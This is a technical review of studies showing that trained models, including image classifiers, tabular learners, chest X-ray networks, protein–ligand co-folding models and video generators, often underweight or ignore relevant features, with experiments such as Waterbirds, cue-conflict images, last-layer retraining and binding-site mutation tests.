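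A model can also do worse on one group of inputs even when every group is equally common. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) built two-label tasks from two equally large groups of photographs. In one task, the easy group contained flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores. Each label covered one class from each group, so the group gave no information about the label. A ResNet-18 reached perfect training accuracy on both groups, but its test accuracy was still lower on the hard one.

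Some of that gap reflects the difficulty of the group itself. To allow for this, Bell and Sagun trained separate networks on each group and measured the gap between them. They then calculated

amplification = gap after joint training / gap after separate training.

Across 30 tasks, the amplification was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler convolutional network. Joint training thus widened the gap for ResNet-18 and narrowed it for LeNet. However, the simpler models in the study were less accurate overall, and may have narrowed the gap only because they did poorly on both groups. Making ResNet-18 wider reduced its amplification to almost 1.

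Bell and Sagun found a similar effect when they trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, with equal numbers of images and matching ages for each race annotation. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap in accuracy was larger than the gap between models trained on each group separately. The gaps shrank substantially when they added Black-annotated faces until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others.

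Accuracy on photographs of household objects was also lower than expected for the poorest quarter of households. That test is less well controlled because the mix of objects differed between income groups.

These experiments show that balanced data do not guarantee equal accuracy, even without distribution shift. They are weaker evidence that simplicity bias is the cause, because Bell and Sagun did not identify a feature that the networks had discounted. Bell and Sagun also tried a penalty that could favour either simpler or more complex functions. A preference for simplicity alone would not explain the result, because every setting reduced amplification to below 1, including those that favoured simpler functions.

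### Irregular patterns in tables

Tabular data allow a more direct test of which patterns a model neglects. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with ensembles of decision trees on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The trees did better at every tuning budget. The study excluded time series and similar data, so distribution shift does not explain the gap.

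To find out why, the team smoothed the training labels by averaging each one with those of nearby rows. A little smoothing markedly reduced the trees' test accuracy but hardly affected the networks'. The networks evidently made little use of the irregular patterns that smoothing removed, even though those patterns helped the trees predict new rows from the same source.

Columns that carried no information about the label also harmed plain networks more than they harmed trees. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated the data, which replaces each column with a mixture of all of them, the networks overtook the trees. Trees split on single columns, so they benefit when each column has its own meaning. A plain network learns as well from the mixtures as from the original columns.

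Later work also suggests that smoothness is only part of the explanation. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) tested two families of smooth models on 55 datasets and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the competitive smooth models and tree ensembles. On the largest dataset, however, a tree ensemble was much more accurate than the polynomial model.

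Pretrained networks have changed the overall ranking since 2022. They take a whole labelled table as input and predict new rows without further training. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 datasets. The pretrained networks were competitive or ahead on tables with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional networks still led on larger tables and on tasks with unseen groups, such as new hospitals.

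In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network with about 400 million weights entirely on artificial tables. Without tuning, it ranked above both tuned tree ensembles and automated systems that take hours to combine many models on a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Its first layer converts each number into waves of many frequencies, which helps the network distinguish values that are close together. The earlier weakness was therefore specific to networks trained from scratch on a single table, and a different design with suitable pretraining can supply a better bias.

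## Image classifiers

In most photographs, an object's outline, surface and background all indicate the same class. To find out which of them a classifier relies on, researchers have to separate them, often by making pictures that would never appear in the training distribution. These pictures can reveal which features a network discounts, but researchers need in-distribution images to show that discounting them causes errors even without distribution shift.

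### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known test of this kind uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes and textures came from 16 categories, such as cats, clocks and bottles. All four networks in the study had classified the source pictures correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category.

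The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Texture was a useful cue in the training data. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn shape. But it classified only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% after normal training.

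The cue-conflict images are outside the networks' training distribution. The networks' answers also do not show whether they failed to extract the shape, extracted it but did not use it, or gave it less weight than the texture.

### Shape preference in later models

The low scores come mainly from networks trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions, score much higher. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) lists shape biases of about 57% to 66% for several of them. One CLIP model dropped from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet, so the preference depends heavily on the training data and task. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the closest match yet to human preferences between shape and texture. Multimodal language models, many of which use CLIP-type networks to process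 images, still make visual errors of their own.

Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures, had a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human score. Some researchers attributed this to its training as a generator. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64, which removes fine texture. When they blurred the test images more, a CLIP-type model with a shape bias of 60% scored steadily higher without retraining. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) similarly reports that masking the texture in the background raises the score. A model can therefore show a higher shape bias just because its input contains less texture.

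### Disputes over the texture finding

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to how shape bias is measured. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The original test also considered only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000 labels. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also disagreed widely about which textures the images contained.

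Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the cue-conflict images spread texture over the background too, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Instead of putting two features in conflict, they weakened one at a time. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. A coarse grid of 3 by 3 mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local parts. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept:

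| Observer | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP-type transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

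The texture result is less decisive than it looks, because the smoothing left about half of the texture in place by the team's own measure. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. In addition, a cue-conflict test shows which feature a network follows when two disagree, while a suppression test shows how much its accuracy depends on one feature when the others still agree. A network could follow texture in a conflict and still classify images well when texture is suppressed, because shape alone gives the same answer.

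The suppressed images are also outside the training distribution, and the test does not identify a discounted feature. But it undermines the claim that convolutional networks are inherently texture-biased. Older networks did depend on small-scale patterns more than people do, and newer ones have narrowed the gap.

### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds experiment tests images from a source with known frequencies. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset in four steps:

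1. They labelled photographs of birds as waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, or landbirds.
2. They cut each bird out of its original photograph.
3. They pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto pictures of oceans or lakes and 5% onto pictures of forests.
4. They pasted 95% of the landbirds onto forests and 5% onto water.

The training set has 4,795 images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
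| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird always determines the label, while the background matches the label in 95% of the training images. The background also usually covers more pixels than the bird, which makes it more available.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly, including all 240 in the rare groups. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The table compares these results with those of two methods that stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly, and of a rule that uses only the background.

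| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background-only rule | 95.0% | 0% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| 300 passes, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |

After one pass, the network behaved much like the background-only rule, as expected if it learns the more available feature first. Further training improved its accuracy on the rare groups but left a large gap between training and test accuracy.

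The training set includes the rare groups, so a new waterbird in a forest is an in-distribution input. The test set's group frequencies differ from the training set's, because Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. They weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to estimate average accuracy on the training distribution.

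At those frequencies, waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the images, so a 40% error rate on them would lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports a test set of 5,794 images. A random sample of that size would contain about 68 waterbirds on land.

Some errors may have other causes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also tests a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the original labels were wrong. The paper also changes the mix of species within the rare group, and most methods then do markedly worse. This second test involves a distribution shift, which the original result did not.

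### Retraining only the last layer

The errors on Waterbirds could mean that the network never learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by changing only the network's last layer, which computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. Their method has three steps:

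1. Train the network on the unbalanced data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of other images in which all four groups are equally common.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, which means the earlier layers had already extracted enough information about the birds to classify most of the rare cases. The starting figure differs from the 60.0% given above because the two teams trained their networks differently.

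A second test shows that the original last layer was using this information, but that the background could outweigh it. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without any retraining. It reached 94% even for a network whose training set contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

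The team also found that the class scores for a whole image are close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background. A network can therefore recognise a gull and still misclassify it. As an invented example, suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and a gull contributes +2 while a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". On a plain grey background, the gull's +2 would give the right answer.

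The new last layer lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, tripling the error rate when groups are weighted by their frequency in the training data. In the common groups, the background helps a network classify birds that are hard to recognise, and a network that relies on it less loses some of that help. Whether the original weighting was a mistake therefore depends partly on how much errors on the rare groups matter. Reweighting methods, which make rare groups count more during training, can involve a similar trade-off.

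The method also worked on the celebrity photographs, where the link between hair colour and sex occurs naturally, unlike the artificial link in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy in recognising blond hair rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped the Waterbirds network extract the birds' features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. Like Shah and colleagues, they used images with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a simple classifier could identify the harder picture's class from the network's features almost as well as if the network had been trained on the harder pictures alone.

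When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every pair in their worst group. The harder feature could still be read easily from the networks if it was a second digit or an item of clothing, so they had extracted it but did not use it. Cars and trucks were harder to read, which suggests that the networks extracted them only partially. The mismatched pairs were in-distribution only for networks trained on some of them.

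Retraining the last layer also helps explain the texture results. Training a new last layer on the repainted photographs, with all earlier layers frozen, raised the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0%. The original network had therefore extracted some shape information but given more weight to texture. Training the whole network on those photographs gave a shape bias of 81.4%, so much of the other shape information was probably missing from the original features or hard to use.

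In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Excessive invariance

A network is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. This is useful when the correct class also stays the same, as when a bird moves slightly to the left. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for changes that alter the correct class but not the network's output.

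They built an invertible network, from whose outputs one can reconstruct the exact input. Some of its outputs are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the others. To construct a test image, the team took three steps:

1. Record the class scores for one image, such as a handwritten 3.
2. Record all the other outputs for a second image, such as a 7.
3. Combine the two sets and run the network backwards to obtain a new image.

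The resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The team could do this with almost any pair of handwritten digits or ImageNet photographs. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as some standard networks, and the team used gradient descent to find nearly the same fault in an ordinary ResNet-152.

The invertible network extracts a feature that it does not use to classify images. It cannot lose information about the input, and a second classifier trained only on the ignored outputs identified the classes better than the network's own scores did. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the original last layer used the bird's features but gave the background more weight.

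Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault partly to cross-entropy, which does not push a network to use more features once a few are enough to predict the training labels. In a simpler test, they added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label. A ResNet made no errors on the training set, but 73.8% of its answers were wrong when the pixel was removed. When they used background textures as the cue instead and then randomly reassigned them, the error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits.

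All of these test images are out-of-distribution. The first kind mixes outputs in ways the training source might never produce, and the second removes or changes a cue that was always reliable in training. The error rates with the planted cues also don't show whether the ResNet failed to extract the digit's shape or extracted it but didn't use it.

### Model metamers

Researchers can use model metamers to find a network's invariances without first guessing which feature it ignores. A metamer is an input that differs from a natural one but produces almost the same activity at a chosen stage of the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activity it produced matched that produced by a natural image. They kept only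 metamers that the network placed in the same class as the original image, then asked people to assign each one to one of 16 categories.

People could generally recognise metamers that matched an early stage of a network. For metamers that matched the latest stages, people's accuracy was close to chance for all ten standard networks, and many of the images looked like noise. The same pattern appeared in two networks that recognise spoken words and in image networks trained without labels.

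Texture bias doesn't explain the result, because training on repainted photographs did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise. Many of the invariances were also specific to one model. The metamers that people found hard to recognise tended to be hard for other networks too.

At the matched stage, the network has nearly the same activity for a photograph and its metamer. A simple classifier reading that activity would have little basis for telling them apart, so the information people use to distinguish them is effectively missing at that stage. This is the closest case to a feature the network never extracted, although earlier stages may still contain that information. But the metamers are synthetic inputs far from the training distribution, and nothing in training required these networks to distinguish objects from noise. The experiment therefore shows how differently networks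 and people group images, but not that the networks misclassify ordinary photographs.

### How oversensitivity and overinvariance coexist

Adversarial perturbations exploit a network's oversensitivity to irrelevant changes. Excessive invariance, or overinvariance, is the opposite fault. One network can have both because it can give too much weight to one feature and too little to another. Suppose a classifier follows the background whenever it conflicts with the bird:

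| Change to the picture | Correct answer | Network's answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a waterbird from a lake to a forest | stays "waterbird" | changes to "landbird" | oversensitive to the background |
| Replace a landbird in a forest with a waterbird | changes to "waterbird" | stays "landbird" | overinvariant to the bird |

Both changes produce the same picture and the same error. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that when a change can be any size, whether an error counts as oversensitivity or overinvariance depends on the image used for comparison.

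Making a network less sensitive to small changes in an image can also make it miss changes that matter. A common defence against adversarial perturbations trains a network to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. If the correct class changes within that distance, this trains the network to ignore the change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led people to choose a different label while the answers of networks with this kind of defence stayed the same. Some of these networks had a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

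Feather and colleagues found that training networks against adversarial perturbations made their metamers easier for people to recognise, though late-stage metamers remained less recognisable than natural images. This is compatible with the result from Tramèr and colleagues, who studied small changes to real images, because metamers start from noise and can be very different from the original. Across 25 networks trained this way, resistance to perturbations did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were.

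### A missed subtype in chest X-rays

Medical labels often group cases that look different and carry different risks. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call such subgroups "hidden stratification" when they go unrecognised. Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays.

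Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain and measured the network's performance on each group separately.

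They used the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The classifier performs poorly on untreated cases, which the overall figure does not show. Untreated cases can be life-threatening, while treated ones are usually benign. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and the team did not alter them, so these are in-distribution errors. Untreated cases make up one in five cases of the disease, so they are not especially rare.

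The network probably used the drain as a shortcut and gave too little weight to signs of the collapsed lung itself. Its AUC on cases without a drain was still well above chance, so it must have used some other evidence, which is consistent with it using those signs but giving more weight to the drain. The network's internal features also partly separated cases with drains from cases without them. When the team clustered those features, 84% of the cases in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. However, the team did not remove drains from images or retrain the last layer, so other explanations remain possible. Collapsed lungs may have been harder to see in the cases without drains, or the network may have extracted the relevant signs poorly.

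A network can perform worse on a subgroup even without an obvious shortcut. In the same study, a network detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures.

Finding such groups remains difficult. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the important ones do not always match the patient information developers have. Automated searches often cluster images by a network's internal features, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks discard variation that seems irrelevant to the label, so these features may no longer show what the missed cases have in common.

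## Models that predict whole structures, such as protein shapes and video

Many models predict an output with many linked parts, such as the position of every atom in a protein or every frame of a video, rather than a single label. Researchers call this structured prediction. The output can look right overall but be wrong in the detail that matters most. Suppose a model predicts the structure of a protein with a drug bound to it, and 30 of the 3,000 atoms belong to the drug. If the model places every protein atom correctly and every drug atom wrongly, it is right about 99% of the atoms, but its prediction is useless to a chemist who wants to know how the drug binds.

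### How co-folding models work

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence. The model also receives the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions tend to change together across these relatives, the amino acids there are probably in contact. The model can also use known structures of related proteins as templates when databases contain them.

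AlphaFold3 and similar co-folding models also predict how a protein binds to a small-molecule ligand, such as a drug. The older approach, docking, fits the ligand into an existing protein structure. Co-folding models instead generate the protein and the ligand together, as *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* explains. Most of them start from random atom positions and remove the noise step by step.

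A ligand's pose is its position and orientation. To score a predicted pose, researchers align the predicted protein with the experimental one and calculate the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted and true positions of the ligand's atoms. They usually count a pose as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å), slightly more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cites a success rate for AlphaFold3 of 80.5% on a standard benchmark, or 93.2% when users specify the binding site.

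### Changing the binding site

A conventional docking program, which scores the forces between atoms, finds the right pose about 60% of the time when users specify the binding site. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 to see whether co-folding models do better because they have learned those forces.

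The first test used CDK2, a human enzyme, and ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the binding site help hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains lie within 3.5 Å of ATP, in three different ways:

- **Removal:** glycine, which has almost no side chain, replaces each one, so most of the attractions disappear.
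- **Packing:** phenylalanine, which has a bulky ring, replaces each one and fills the pocket.
- **Inversion:** an amino acid of very different size and polarity replaces each one.

Masters and colleagues also ran detailed physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

| Binding site | Probability that ATP is bound, from simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
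| Original | 61% | All four found the binding mode |
| Removal | 42% | All four kept the same binding mode |
| Packing | 0% | All four still favoured the site, and two kept ATP entirely inside it |
| Inversion | 0% | ATP stayed in the site, with little change in its pose |

Keeping ATP in place after removal may not be a mistake, since ATP was also bound much of the time in the simulations. Packing and inversion are stronger tests. Several predictions for those sites had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

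The models' training data included the structure of CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme whose structure with a particular inhibitor was not in that data. Three of the four models found the original pose and kept nearly the same pose after every change. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, failed even on the unaltered protein.

The team then made the same three changes to 285 protein–ligand complexes and tested only AlphaFold3. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in place. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% kept the original pose, depending on the change, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins. AlphaFold3 therefore moved many ligands in response to the mutations, but left a large share in sites that should no longer hold them.

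The models also responded unevenly to altered ligands. Adding methyl groups to glucose removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. In the simulations, the probability of binding was 91% for ordinary glucose, 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and zero with three or more. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the ligand out of the pocket, while Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site throughout. Chai-1 was more sensitive but also failed to match the physics, because it displaced the ligand after the first methyl group, when the simulations still favoured binding.

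In another test, the team replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with up to three positively charged groups. With three groups, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 placed the ligand partly outside the binding site, but the other two models hardly moved it.

### What the reviewers disputed

In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that developers designed these models for pairs known to bind, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they cannot recognise a pair that doesn't. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, but it could put it anywhere on the protein's surface, and these models kept placing it in the same pocket.

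Another reviewer argued that only predictions with confidence above 90 should count, because users know to distrust the rest. The team replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 complexes reached that level even without mutations, although about 80% of the predictions were correct. Ligands also stayed in altered sites about as often at high confidence as at low.

The same reviewer asked for experimental evidence that the changes prevent binding. Masters and colleagues had none and relied on simulations of a few of the complexes. Two less computationally demanding physics-based methods disagreed with the simulations. One scored the packed site as a better fit for ATP than the original, and the other, a docking program, placed a version of ATP with three positive charges near its original pose. Some physics-based methods therefore make similar mistakes. To show that the mutations had not unfolded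 the proteins, the team reported that AlphaFold3 still predicted nearly the same fold for 95% of them, but this evidence comes from the model being tested.

The models' inputs may be part of the cause. Masters and colleagues suggest that a database search for a mutated protein probably finds the same related sequences and templates as a search for the original, so much of the input stays the same. A reviewer objected that researchers already knew this about AlphaFold. The team replied that sequence alignments contain no co-evolutionary information about small molecules, and that Chai-1 made similar errors without relying on alignments. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that AlphaFold3 depends heavily on alignments while Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not, so unchanged alignments cannot be the whole explanation.

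The altered side chains had some effect on the models' predictions. After inversion, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 placed part of ATP flat against a tryptophan that the mutations had introduced, which is a realistic interaction. This is consistent with the models using the side chains but giving more weight to other features, such as the overall sequence. But a protein that has lost its whole binding site at once is an artificial input, and the test does not show how often the models make such errors on natural proteins.

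### Ligands that bind outside the main site

Allosteric ligands, which bind outside a protein's main site, allow a similar test with real molecules and unaltered proteins. Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca tested three co-folding models on 16 proteins with known structures for both allosteric ligands and orthosteric ligands, which bind in the main site. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* (2025), Pat Walters reports that the models often put the allosteric ligand in the main site. Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1, which placed most of the orthosteric ligands correctly but missed most of the allosteric ones by more than 10 Å.

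All these structures were public before 2021, so the models' training data probably included them. The public database contains hundreds of structures with ligands in main sites and only a few with allosteric ligands. A model that always places the ligand in the main site would therefore be right about most ligands and wrong about the allosteric ones. The protein is the same in both cases, so the model has to predict the site from the ligand's structure.

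This is closer to an in-distribution failure than the mutation tests are, although Nittinger's team chose the proteins deliberately rather than at random. Walters cautions that nobody has a clear explanation for the errors. Another result suggests that the models can find the second site. When Nittinger's team supplied two copies of the allosteric ligand, so that one could fill the main site, the models placed half the ligands within 2.5 Å of the right location.

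Later tests found the same tendency. Walters reports in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* (2025) that Boltz-2 put most allosteric ligands in the main site. In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, every model tested put the allosteric drug zovegalisib in the ATP site of its target enzyme, about 16 Å from where it binds. The models predicted the enzyme's overall fold correctly, so a score for the whole structure would have reflected little of the error.

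### Proteins with two folds

Some natural proteins switch between two folds, often when they bind to another molecule. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins. Both folds of each protein were probably in AlphaFold2's training data. A method succeeded on a protein only if it produced both folds. AlphaFold3 succeeded on 7 proteins. All versions and techniques combined, including some that altered the sequence alignments to vary the predictions, succeeded on 32 proteins after more than 280,000 attempts.

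A sequence alone may not determine which fold a protein has at a given moment, so a model that returns only one fold is not necessarily wrong. However, the team also supplied many of the binding partners that can trigger a switch. This produced only nine successes, seven of which other methods had already found from the protein chain alone. AlphaFold2 also made poor use of evidence in the alignments. Earlier work had found co-evolutionary signals for both folds in 56 of these proteins, but AlphaFold2 did not predict both folds for 35 of them.

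Confidence scores did not help identify the correct alternatives. With the technique that found the most fold switches, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known fold, and the share was nearly 70% among the highest-ranked predictions. When one fold had lower energy than the other, AlphaFold2 favoured the lower-energy fold about half the time, no better than chance.

Chakravarty and colleagues also tested seven fold switchers outside the training data and found the alternative fold for only one, despite making about 280,000 more predictions. They conclude that some of AlphaFold's successes came from memorised structures. The comparison between the two groups is weak evidence for this because seven proteins is a small sample. If the true success rate were 35%, there would be almost a one-in-four chance of at most one success in seven. The failures among the 92 are more informative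 because they involve natural proteins whose alternative folds were available for training.

### New ligands and familiar proteins

The Runs N' Poses benchmark measures how a model's accuracy varies with similarity to the training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* uses it to test four co-folding models on 2,600 protein–ligand systems. Accuracy was lower on systems less similar to the training structures, and Walters describes the decline as almost linear. Walters also found that eight structures in a widely used benchmark were nearly identical to structures made public before 2021, so a high average score can come partly from near-copies.

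Runs N' Poses uses real proteins and ligands, but the correlation between accuracy and similarity to the training data does not show why accuracy falls on unfamiliar systems. Those systems might be harder for other reasons, such as more flexible binding sites. In late 2025, the developers of two newer models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, reported results on the same benchmark. PEARL improved on earlier models, but both still did markedly worse on systems that differed from their training data.

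Co-folding can still work well on new ligands. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) tested three models on 551 previously unpublished ligands of Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of these, 489 had experimental structures clear enough to score. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of the true pose, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and DOCK3.7, a standard docking program, placed 40%. Accuracy was not meaningfully related to a ligand's similarity to those in the training data.

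This result shows that co-folding models can do more than reproduce ligands they were trained on, but it does not contradict Runs N' Poses. The new ligands bind a familiar protein, Mac1, and up to 326 of the research group's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs. Many of the new ligands also shared one of a few chemical scaffolds. A reviewer added that the comparison might be unfair to docking, which used only one of the dozens of available Mac1 structures. The team replied that this choice was reasonable, though not necessarily the best.

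The models were much worse at predicting rare changes in Mac1's own shape. AlphaFold3 predicted 4 of the 19 cases in which part of the protein's backbone had flipped and none of the 20 in which a loop had opened. It often still placed the ligand correctly. In their replies to reviewers, the researchers called this "somewhat unsettling". They suggested that the models may rely on familiar interactions, such as those of a chemical group that resembles part of ATP, without modelling the physics of the whole complex.

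The study also examined molecules that docking had selected for three other proteins. Some of these molecules turned out not to bind. AlphaFold3's confidence score separated binders from non-binders less well than docking scores did, although docking had an advantage because it had selected the candidates. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting binding strength, beat docking on one of the three proteins. A model can therefore be good at placing ligands that bind but poor at recognising those that don't, as the mutation tests also suggest.

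### Video models that copy the nearest case

Simulated videos let researchers control which cases a model encounters in training. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models to continue videos of simple moving and colliding shapes from the first few frames. For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million weights had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new scenes with sizes and speeds within the training range, close to the 0.010 that came from the measuring method itself. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it.

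To find out which features the models used to match new scenes to training cases, the team left out certain combinations. In one test, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. When the first frames showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square as soon as it began generating new frames. It likewise turned red squares into red balls. This happened in all 1,400 tests. Similar tests with other pairs of features gave the order

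colour > size > velocity > shape,

in which a model keeps the feature on the left and changes the one on the right to match a training example.

This is a case of exemplar-based generalisation. The first frames clearly show a ball, and objects never change shape in the training videos. But "blue objects are squares" fits those videos just as well as "objects keep their shape", and the model followed the colour rule. The test deliberately used combinations missing from the training videos, so it shows which rule the model favours, but not that the model makes errors on scenes like those it was trained on.

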